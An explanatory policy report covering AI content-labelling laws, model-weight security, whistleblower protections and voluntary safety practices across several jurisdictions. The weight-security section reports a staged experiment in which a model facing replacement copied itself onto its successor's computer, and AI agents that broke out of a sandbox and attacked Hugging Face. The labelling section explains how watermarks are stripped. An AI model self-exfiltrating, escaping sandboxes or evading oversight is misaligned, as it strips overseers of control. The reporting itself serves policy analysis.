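Under Illinois's own rules, the accord cannot replace the state's audit, because it is neither a federal law nor guidance that requires audits. Congress could still preempt the state law. According to CSIS, the administration recommended in March 2026 that Congress preempt state AI laws the administration considers cumbersome. If Congress did that and left audits to the accord, it would end the only legal requirement in the United States to audit a frontier developer, possibly before the first audit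 in 2028.

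## Labelling AI-generated content

In the fifth White House commitment of July 2023, companies promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and pictures. China, South Korea, India, California and the European Union now have labelling laws. These laws reach far more companies than the frontier laws do, including small app makers and, in some places, social media platforms.

The companies agreed to "develop robust mechanisms", such as watermarks or provenance data, which records where a file came from. They would apply these only to systems introduced after the mechanism was ready, so a company that never finished one would not have to label anything. The promise did not cover text. The pledge's limit to models more powerful than those already on the market also applied. Wang and colleagues note that the July document used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as the comparison for images. When eight more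 companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

### Three ways to mark content

A visible label is a word, icon, logo or spoken notice that people can see or hear. Anyone can crop a logo out of the corner of a picture. When OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video app in September 2025, it made the logo move around the frame, but within about a week websites were offering to erase it.

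Signed metadata is information stored in the file next to the picture or sound. The best-known kind, Content Credentials, follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The metadata records which tool made the file and how people edited it, and a digital signature lets software detect tampering. A screenshot is a new file with none of this information. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* also notes that the standard cannot stop someone from removing the metadata.

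A hidden watermark is a pattern in the content itself that people don't notice but a detector can find. In an image, the pattern is made of tiny changes to the pixels. In text, it can be a slight preference for certain words. Suppose a secret key puts half of the possible next words on a favoured list, and the model chooses from that list 70% of the time. Ordinary writing would use about 100 favoured words in a 200-word passage, while the model would use about 140. The odds of reaching 140 by chance are below one in ten million, so anyone with the key can be confident that the passage is watermarked. In a ten-word sentence, the model would use about seven favoured words, but ordinary writing would use at least seven about 17% of the time, so the count is weak evidence. Someone can also remove the pattern by asking another model to paraphrase the text or redraw the image.

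Signed metadata and hidden watermarks fail in different circumstances, so it makes sense to combine them. The EU's voluntary code on labelling generally calls for companies to use both because no single technique is enough, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. If someone strips the metadata from a file, a watermark can also help software find a stored copy of it.

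Labelling doesn't work if the person making the content controls the software and wants to hide the content's origin. The first public version of the image generator Stable Diffusion added a watermark, but a user could switch it off by deleting one line of code. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a picture is real.

### What the laws require

The EU and California have both changed the start dates of their labelling rules. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which covers labelling, has applied since 2 August 2026. A late amendment delayed the requirement to add machine-readable marks until 2 December for generators already on the market, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The extension covers only this marking duty, so organisations that must put visible labels on deepfakes have had to do so since August. The European Commission's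 question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, could be read as giving them the extension too.

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024, with a start date of 1 January 2026. AB 853 then moved the date to 2 August 2026, which LexBlog describes as an attempt to align with the EU. SB 1000 rewrote the act on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately. The California entries in the table come from the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026).

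| Law | In force | Who must act | Visible label | Machine-readable mark | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Generators, platforms and users who post | Yes, where content could mislead | Yes, in metadata; watermarks encouraged | None of their own; other laws apply |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Businesses that offer AI products or services | Yes, for realistic fakes | Allowed in place of a visible label on other content, with a notice to the user | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000); the government has promised a grace period of at least a year |
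| India's amended IT rules | 20 February 2026 | Services that help users create or share such content | Yes | Yes, where feasible | Platform can lose its legal immunity for users' posts |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marks from older generators | Generators; organisations that use them | Yes, for deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest | Yes, for audio, images, video and text | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
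| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026, rewritten 30 September; platforms from 1 January 2027 | Generators; large platforms | Not on the content; platforms must show users its origin | Yes, for images, video and audio | $5,000 per violation, with each day a separate violation |

#### Who must label

Suppose someone uses an AI app to make a realistic video of a mayor taking a bribe, and posts it on a social network.

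In China, the app must add a visible label and record the video's origin in its metadata. The person must declare that the video is artificial when posting it. The network must check the metadata and add its own notice for viewers. If there is no metadata but the network detects signs of AI, it must label the video as suspected AI content. India's rules also involve all three, since the largest platforms must ask users for a declaration, use technical tools to check it, and display a label.

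The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generation apps to mark the files those apps produce. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that they are deepfakes, but private individuals who make them for personal reasons have no duty to label them because the act doesn't count them as "deployers". The act doesn't require social networks to label deepfakes either, although the EU's separate law on online platforms lists labelling them as one way very large platforms can reduce risks. South Korea puts the labelling duty on businesses that provide AI services, not on their users.

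California requires the app that generates a video to mark the file. From 2027, AB 2713 requires platforms with more than two million monthly users to look for provenance data in the video and tell viewers if the data identifies it as AI-generated (CalMatters, 2026). Platforms also may not knowingly strip the data. But they can ignore any mark that doesn't work with widely adopted standards, so a company's private watermark might never lead to a notice.

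One company often both develops a model and runs the app built on it, but these can be different companies. The EU and California mainly put the duty to mark content on whoever provides the generating system. In California, a provider that licenses its system must tell the licensee about the law. If the provider learns that the licensee has disabled the marks, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice, and the licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. The provider does not have to check what licensees do.

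#### Visible labels and hidden marks

California originally required AI generators to add a hidden mark to content and offer users an optional visible label. SB 1000 removed the visible option. The legislature found that "conflicting manifest [visible] and latent [hidden] provenance information" damages trust. Under the old rules, a user could decline the visible label while the file's hidden mark identified it as AI content. Generators still add the hidden mark, but the visible notice is now left to platforms, so someone who receives an AI-generated video by email or on a small platform may see no notice.

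SB 1000 also removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the act now covers any generator that the public can use in California. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) adds that SB 1000 ended an exemption for services offering only their own films, television or streaming, but kept the one for video games.

The EU and China require machine-readable marks on text as well as other media, while California's duty covers only images, video and audio. Marks work worst on text. In the EU, Article 50 requires only a mark in a machine-readable format, and the voluntary code calls for watermarks. *L'UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA* (Loupia, 2026) incorrectly describes the EU's December requirement as an invisible watermark.

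#### How hard a mark must be to remove

California has the strictest wording. The hidden mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", a standard that Content Credentials alone cannot meet. Article 50 requires technical solutions that are, in the European Commission's words, "effective, interoperable, robust, and reliable". China requires less of the label itself and relies more on a ban on maliciously deleting, altering or forging labels.

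Both the European and Californian standards apply only as far as is technically feasible. That qualification will probably decide many disputes, since no current mark resists every determined attempt to remove it. A company that uses no watermark would have trouble arguing that watermarks are infeasible when its competitors use them, but one whose watermark fails against a new attack would have a much better defence.

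As with the code for general-purpose models, companies that sign the labelling code can rely on it to show compliance. The incentive to sign is stronger here because companies that don't sign must satisfy national authorities rather than the Commission alone, and those authorities may assess the same methods differently.

#### What breaking the rules costs

The EU's maximum fine is the largest by far. In California, a company whose generator failed to mark its output for 30 days would owe at least $150,000, and could owe much more if a court treated each unmarked file as a violation. The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can all sue, whereas only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53. Under India's rules, a platform could lose its immunity from lawsuits over what its users post, which a large platform may fear more than a fine.

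### From developing a mark to applying one

In the White House pledge, the companies promised tools to check whether their own systems had made a piece of content, and California's law requires a free tool that does this. The companies also said a mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. The law requires a mark to give the names of the provider and system, the version, the time and a unique identifier, and generally forbids the checking tool to reveal personal information.

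The biggest change was from a promise to develop a marking mechanism to a duty to mark output. Under the pledge, the companies decided when the mechanism was ready and which later systems would use it. California requires that a provider "shall include" the hidden mark, and Article 50 requires providers to ensure that output carries one. A company that developed a working watermark but released unmarked images would have made progress on the pledge but would break both laws. Neither law limits the duty to models more powerful than earlier ones.

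Labelling has moved from step 2 of the five-step scale, a voluntary commitment, to step 4, a duty to carry out the practice. Nobody has to audit the results, but California's free tool lets a journalist or regulator generate an image and check it for the mark. This makes labelling much easier to verify than a company's account of its internal risk assessments.

### How many companies label

Companies were slow to keep the promise. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that 38% applied adequate machine-readable marks and 18% applied visible labels for deepfakes. These percentages count every generator equally, however popular it is, so they don't show what share of AI images carry a mark.

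Platforms also often failed to pass the information on to viewers. In 2025 the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated items on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled about 30%. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a single Sora video containing Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description.

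These tests took place before the European and Californian duties began, so they measure what companies did without those laws. The European Commission (2026) listed about 190 signatories to the EU's labelling code at the end of July 2026 and 266 by 18 November. Of those 266, 103 had signed the part for providers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral. xAI, Midjourney and Stability AI were not on the November list, although Stability had made the White House pledge in 2023. Signatures are weak evidence of labelling, because a company may label its content well or badly whether or not it has signed.

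### Why labelling became law in so many places

Fake content was already hurting people when legislators took up the subject. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. That January, voters in New Hampshire received calls imitating President Biden's voice that told them not to vote in the state's primary. *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of AB 2713 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites deepfake pornography, scams and political disinformation. By contrast, the harms that SB 53 defines as catastrophic had not happened, so legislators had to act on forecasts.

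Labels would probably not have prevented either of those frauds. Neither the employee on the video call nor the voters on the telephone had a file to check, and criminals can choose tools that add no marks. Labels are more useful when content spreads after its maker has posted it honestly, and when platforms and journalists want to trace material from mainstream apps.

Labelling also resembles existing consumer law, which commonly requires sellers to disclose facts that buyers would want to know. Banning fakes is harder, at least in the United States. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws against election deepfakes, one for violating free speech and the other because federal law protects platforms. A hidden mark that records a file's origin restricts much less speech than a ban, though companies could still object that the state is compelling them to speak.

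A government can also require labels without having a frontier developer in its territory. Every country has people who see fake videos, and many already regulate the platforms that carry them. India could add labelling to its existing rules for online platforms, but a law on safety frameworks would apply to few Indian companies.

Companies also had some reason to accept a common rule. A company can write a safety framework alone, but its content marks are of little use unless other companies' platforms read them. SB 1000's findings call for "widely accepted technical standards", and the law gives platforms a reason to support them.

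#### Governments that did not wait for companies

China required conspicuous labels on deepfake audio and video from January 2020 and extended its rules to more kinds of AI-generated content in January 2023, six months before the White House pledge. The European Commission proposed a duty to disclose deepfakes in April 2021, and lawmakers later added the duty to mark content in machine-readable form. Texas and California passed laws against election deepfakes in 2019.

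These early rules mostly concerned what viewers should be told, or what people could publish. Companies and their standards groups developed most of the technical methods, including signed metadata, watermarks and tools to read them, and later laws used these methods. India's October 2025 draft rules would have gone further than any company had, by requiring a label to cover at least 10% of an image or the first 10% of an audio clip. Industry groups objected, and the final rules require a prominent label without fixing its size.

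## Security of model weights and protection of whistleblowers

Usually only a company's employees know how well it guards its model weights. Legislators wrote both weight security and whistleblower protection into law, although companies had a poor record on both. Companies had promised to secure their weights but published little evidence that they did. They had made no pledge on whistleblowers in 2023 or 2024, and OpenAI had used its contracts to keep former staff quiet.

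### What a thief could do with the weights

In the third White House commitment, companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property. They would limit access to staff whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. Wang and colleagues gave the signatories an average score of 17% on this commitment, though the companies had not agreed to publish their security practices.

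Customers normally use a closed model through the developer's servers, where the company can screen conversations and close accounts. A thief with the weights could run the model elsewhere without these controls, and the developer could not recall the copy. The thief could train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. A rival company or government that stole the weights would also get an expensive model without paying to train it.

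Appendix 4 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists the main safeguards for model weights. A company registers every device that stores the weights, encrypts them in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only in temporary memory. It authorises specific people and programs to use the weights and reviews those permissions at least every six months. It also checks the backgrounds of staff who could access them and hires or trains people to attack its defences.

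Another safeguard is a limit on how fast data can leave the system. Suppose a model has a trillion one-byte weights, or one terabyte in total. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a thief could copy them in about 22 hours. At one megabit per second, the theft would take about three months, which would give security staff much longer to notice.

How much security a company needs for its model weights depends on whom it wants to keep out. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five security levels, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the top-priority operations of the most capable states. METR set the third level, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, as the minimum in its example framework for developers.

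### Europe's named attackers and California's descriptions

Companies that sign the EU's Code must write a security goal that identifies the attackers their safeguards should stop. According to METR, the goal must cover at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The minimum does not expressly include foreign intelligence services, and Anthropic has said it cannot promise adequate security against them on its own.

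The Code's section on insider threats also covers sabotage by models and "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the California bill, cites an experiment in which a model due for replacement copied itself onto the computer meant for its successor. Researchers staged the situation, so the experiment shows that a model may attempt this, but not that one could get past real defences. The Code's main safeguard is a sandbox, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken out of a sandbox.

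Signatories may replace a listed safeguard with another if they explain to the AI Office how the replacement achieves the same objective. They can't drop the objective, such as preventing unauthorised copying to devices the company doesn't manage.

SB 53 sets no such objectives. A large frontier developer must describe how it secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", and can be fined for not following that description, but the developer decides which attackers to prepare for. As elsewhere in the framework, a specific promise, such as requiring two people to approve every access to the weights, is easier to enforce than a vague one.

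It is also doubtful whether a model counts as a "party". The framework must separately cover models that get around oversight during internal use, which partly fills the gap. New York and Illinois use the same wording on weights, though New York requires a detailed description and the Illinois duty starts only in 2028. In all three states, companies may redact details that would weaken their security. This is sensible, but the public and usually the Attorney General must then depend on insiders to learn that a company has stopped following its own rules.

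### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing company shares they had already earned. After the report, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it had never taken back anyone's equity. William Saunders, who had resigned from an OpenAI safety team that February, described the terms to a US Senate hearing in September.

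In June 2024, Saunders and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because these mainly protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to:

- stop using contracts that forbid criticism about risks;
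- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed that September, would have protected contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees. The working group he then appointed made an argument similar to the letter's. It pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law and suggested that legislators consider protecting a wider range of reports.

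### Who may report what, and to whom

The table compares the main rules, including the Illinois act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's and New York's general whistleblower laws cover every industry. The entries for these laws draw on the Institute for Law & AI's analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

| Rule | Protected people | What they may report | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
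| California's general law | Any employee | Violations of the law | Government agencies; supervisors; colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Attorney General; federal authorities; supervisors; colleagues in the protected group with authority to act |
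| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, for the Illinois act | As in SB 53, plus the state emergency management agency |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Violations of the law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors; public bodies |
| EU Code of Practice (example of good practice) | Anyone who learned the information through work for the company | Systemic risks | Competent authorities |
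| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and former staff, among others | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | The company; authorities; the public in limited cases |

SB 53 bans retaliation against the employees it protects and requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Developers must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly updates to officers and directors, except any the report accuses. If an employee shows in court that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This burden of proof matters more than the official penalty, which the Institute for Law & AI puts at no more than $10,000.

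Illinois copied the ban and the internal channel but not these court rules. It also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to cover good-faith reports of violations of SB 315. METR notes that the amendment does not specify who must receive the report, so it may protect an employee who goes to the press. An earlier Illinois bill also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers.

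The Code has the weakest protection for whistleblowers. METR describes the yearly notice to workers about whistleblower policy as a commitment, but Measure 8.3 lists it, along with not retaliating, among examples of a healthy risk culture. The Directive is enforceable, and it is the only one of these rules that expressly protects going public, for example when the public faces imminent danger. But it covers employees whose contracts fall under EU law, so an engineer in San Francisco could use the AI Office's online reporting tool without having the Directive's protection at work.

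New York's RAISE Act originally had a whistleblower section covering employees and contractors, but legislators removed it. The official California analysis of September 2025 still describes the section as part of the bill New York's legislature had passed, apparently because it relied on an earlier version. The act is one of the few texts in CSIS's comparison without such protections. New York workers have lost less than this suggests, because the state's general law covers contractors and reports of danger even when nobody has broken a law, and doesn't require the danger to threaten more than 50 people. A contractor who tests models therefore has better protection in New York than in California, despite California's special law.

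### How many workers SB 53 leaves out

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, reports that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, in the final weeks before the bill passed, limited the special protection to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and many do safety work. The Assembly committee's analysis warned that outside red-teamers and auditors would have no protection.

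Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told Winshell that companies worried about their trade secrets and about being "dragged in public". The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, and the campaign group Oakland Privacy had backed earlier drafts and regretted that the bill was narrowed. Senator Wiener told Winshell he could not recall the details of the late changes.

The criticism is right about the special protection but leaves out part of the general law. SB 53 preserves section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects any employee who reasonably believes that an employer has broken the law and reports it to a government agency. SB 53 also makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework or mislead the public about it, so section 1102.5 now covers many safety reports that it did not cover before.

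If an engineer on a product team learns that the company skipped a biological-weapons trial promised in its framework, the general law protects the engineer for telling the Attorney General. If the framework never promised a trial, the company may have broken no law, and the engineer has no clear protection for reporting that the model is dangerous. A colleague on the safety team would be protected for making the same report if the danger is great enough to be a catastrophic risk. A contractor who ran the company's red-teaming has no protection under either law unless a court decides that the contractor is really an employee.

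The general protection is therefore weakest where companies have promised least, which is the problem described in the 2024 letter. The boundaries of the special group are also unclear. The whistleblower chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which includes theft of model weights that causes only property loss. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a broad reading could therefore cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only the safety team. Employees have to decide whether to speak without knowing which reading a court will choose.

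Winshell also reports that workers gain protection only once harm has occurred, except for predicted catastrophes. This description is stricter than the statute, which requires only that an employee in the special group have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic danger exists or that the company has violated the act. The high threshold for a catastrophe may still deter people, since few can estimate whether a new kind of failure would kill 40 people or 60.

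SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent safety staff from going to the Attorney General, but it doesn't protect public criticism, which OpenAI's old exit agreement mainly targeted. The California law would do little for a departing employee who gave up the right to speak to journalists. It also gives no role to the independent expert body proposed in the letter.

### Why both became law

Weight security appealed to people who cared little about AI safety. Companies already wanted to protect an expensive asset, and governments worried about foreign theft. CSIS found security measures in all nine texts it compared except Anthropic's proposal, and considered them consistent with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which warns against theft by malicious actors though it otherwise calls for deregulation. The state laws were also cheap to comply with, because they let companies choose their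 level of security. Requiring companies to withstand foreign intelligence services would have cost far more, and no state has tried to do so.

Lawmakers could copy existing whistleblower protections. Federal laws already protected workers who report hazards in aviation, railways and car manufacturing, and California had a general statute and a hotline run by its Attorney General. The new duty was mainly not to punish whistleblowers, so it added little cost. The idea also appealed to groups outside AI safety. The California Federation of Labor Unions supported SB 53, and a Democrat and a Republican led the 2024 Senate hearing at which Saunders testified.

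Industry groups argued that existing law was enough and that SB 53 created a special rule for one industry. *More on SB 53*, a critical commentary, also pointed to California's existing protections. Its suggested explanation for the whistleblower rules in AI bills was that the founders and staff of the leading companies have long regarded their own work as potentially catastrophic. The argument that existing law is enough has some force for reports of illegal conduct, but not for reports of dangers that break no law.

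By 2026 the largest companies had accepted narrower whistleblower protections. According to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*, OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of Illinois's SB 315, which bars developers from using contracts to stop safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the state.

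## Practices that stayed voluntary

None of the three state laws requires a developer to shut down a model, stop work on a dangerous one or warn its rivals about a safety problem. The United Kingdom, Japan and Canada rely almost entirely on pledges, codes and voluntary reports, and the US Congress has not passed a frontier AI law.

### Shutting down a model

California's vetoed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a model the bill covered. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy or modified version of the model that the developer controlled. Developers would also have had to describe in their safety protocols when they would use this ability. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee,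 operators of computing clusters would have needed a way to cut off customers who were training an advanced model.

Supporters of open models raised the main objection. Nobody can switch off a copy that a stranger has downloaded, so a strict shutdown duty would have made it illegal to release the weights of a large model. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, also argued in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer could turn off. The phrase "controlled by the developer" dealt with the first problem, because a company that released its weights had no duty to stop other people's copies. But the duty therefore did least for models with released weights, which are the hardest to recall.

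Another worry was that a sudden shutdown could harm customers, such as a hospital or power company that depended on a model. The bill required developers to take disruption to critical infrastructure into account.

No later state law includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills moved toward transparency and away from liability after SB 1047, partly because of the controversy it caused. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it responds to critical safety incidents, but that description need not include a shutdown procedure. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system, for example with a "stop" button, but the EU has postponed this requirement. It also applies to the system in use, not to the frontier model inside it.

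Some developers have built the ability to halt model output anyway. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. But OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face published an account of the attack, so a faster halt system would have made little difference without better monitoring.

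In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. One supporter argued, in an endorsement published by the Office of Rep. Lieu, that "no law guarantees" that companies can shut down a system that has slipped out of human control. The bill would require the largest developers to maintain that ability, report incidents and preserve forensic records. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had also come to support the idea.

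### Stopping development above a risk threshold

At Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below their thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to that promise, but it applies only to companies that sign it, and those companies judge for themselves whether a risk is acceptable.

The AI Act gives the European Commission a power that doesn't depend on the Code. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses. The Commission can act against a particular model after officials have found a problem, but this power doesn't require a company to stop on its own, and it would be hard to use against a model still in training.

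New York's legislature passed a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk, then repealed it before it took effect. California can enforce a company's promise to stop only if the company has put one in its framework. China requires public AI services to pass an assessment before release, but the assessment mostly concerns content.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers, including chief executives, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked Washington to back international work on methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Rep. Whitesides's office presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response. The bill would have CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors, but it would not give officials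 the power to change the pace of development.

### Sharing safety information with rivals

In the White House commitments, companies promised to work toward sharing information about risks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, an industry body whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. State laws require reports to officials, but none requires a developer to warn its competitors.

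Antitrust law makes companies cautious about some safety conversations with competitors. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Telling a competitor about a new trick for getting round safeguards does little harm to competition. But if two companies tell each other when their next models will be ready, or agree to delay them until both have better safeguards, customers may have to wait longer for a better product.

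A good motive may not be enough to defend an agreement among AI companies to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because a race is dangerous would be relying on quite a similar argument.

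#### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argue that the leaders agreed to coordinate a slowdown, and that this would reduce the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

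The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, which is the weakest part of their case. Executives can support the same idea in public without committing their companies to anything, and Altman's reply mainly welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. But a court can infer an agreement from what competitors signal to each other, especially if they then act alike. The suit may therefore discourage detailed public talk about pacing even if it fails.

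Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American courts largely protect competitors who lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. So if the four companies want everyone to slow down, they are on much safer legal ground asking for a law than agreeing among themselves to do it.

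#### Whether to grant a waiver

Amodei foresaw the antitrust problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman answered that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the question in November, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

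Guidance would show companies which conversations the government considers harmless, with less risk of protecting a cartel. But it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, who brought the September lawsuit, so protection against them has to come from a statute. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Under the White House Accord, six companies meet to work out common safety standards with the government mediation that Amodei wanted, but signing the accord at the White House does not by itself give them the Act's antitrust defence.

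A bipartisan bill from July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would address the less controversial kind of sharing. The Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) describes it as following the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts sharing information about cyber threats from antitrust law, but not exchanges about "future competitive planning". An AI law with the same limits would let companies warn each other about attacks without exempting discussions of release dates.

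### Britain, Japan and Canada

The British government hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023 and founded the first government institute for testing frontier models, now called the AI Security Institute. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but its government had still not introduced a bill when Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026.

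Burnham said that AI could be approaching a point where it improves itself with little or no human direction. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to agree a Manchester Compact with four aims, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
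- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These aims largely overlap with existing pledges and state laws. The government has not said whether the compact would be binding. It has only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with independent evaluation. Britain will seek this agreement before it introduces a domestic AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

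Ministers have a reasonable argument for seeking a G20 standard before legislating. The leading American developers could withhold a model from a medium-sized market with strict rules, but a G20 standard would be harder to avoid. However, the G20 includes the United States and China and normally works by consensus, so waiting for it gives the least willing members a say over British policy. Britain is ready to legislate alone on related subjects. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government says it will pass, would require essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

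Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 aims to encourage AI research and use, and it imposes almost no duties on companies. It asks businesses to cooperate with government policy, lets officials investigate harmful cases and give advice, and contains no fines. The government was more worried that Japan was falling behind in AI than that its companies were building dangerous models, and it could still use existing criminal and consumer law against misuse.

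Japan has had more influence through the G7 group of rich democracies. During its presidency in 2023, the group agreed on the Hiroshima code of conduct, which lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing before release, reporting incidents and investing in security. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, added a reporting framework in February 2025. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they carry out the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first twenty organisations to take part included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several large Japanese companies.

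Because the OECD asks every company the same questions, the answers are easier to compare than safety frameworks that each company designs for itself. But answering is voluntary, and the OECD does not audit the replies. A false answer could still violate consumer law in the company's home country.

In 2022 Canada proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a wider privacy bill, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The act would have set duties for high-impact systems and imposed large fines. Critics found it vague because it left many definitions to later regulations. The minister for AI appointed in 2025 preferred lighter rules. Companies can still sign Canada's 2023 voluntary code for generative AI, and the country also has an AI safety institute.

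#### The Paris Call

Canada joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

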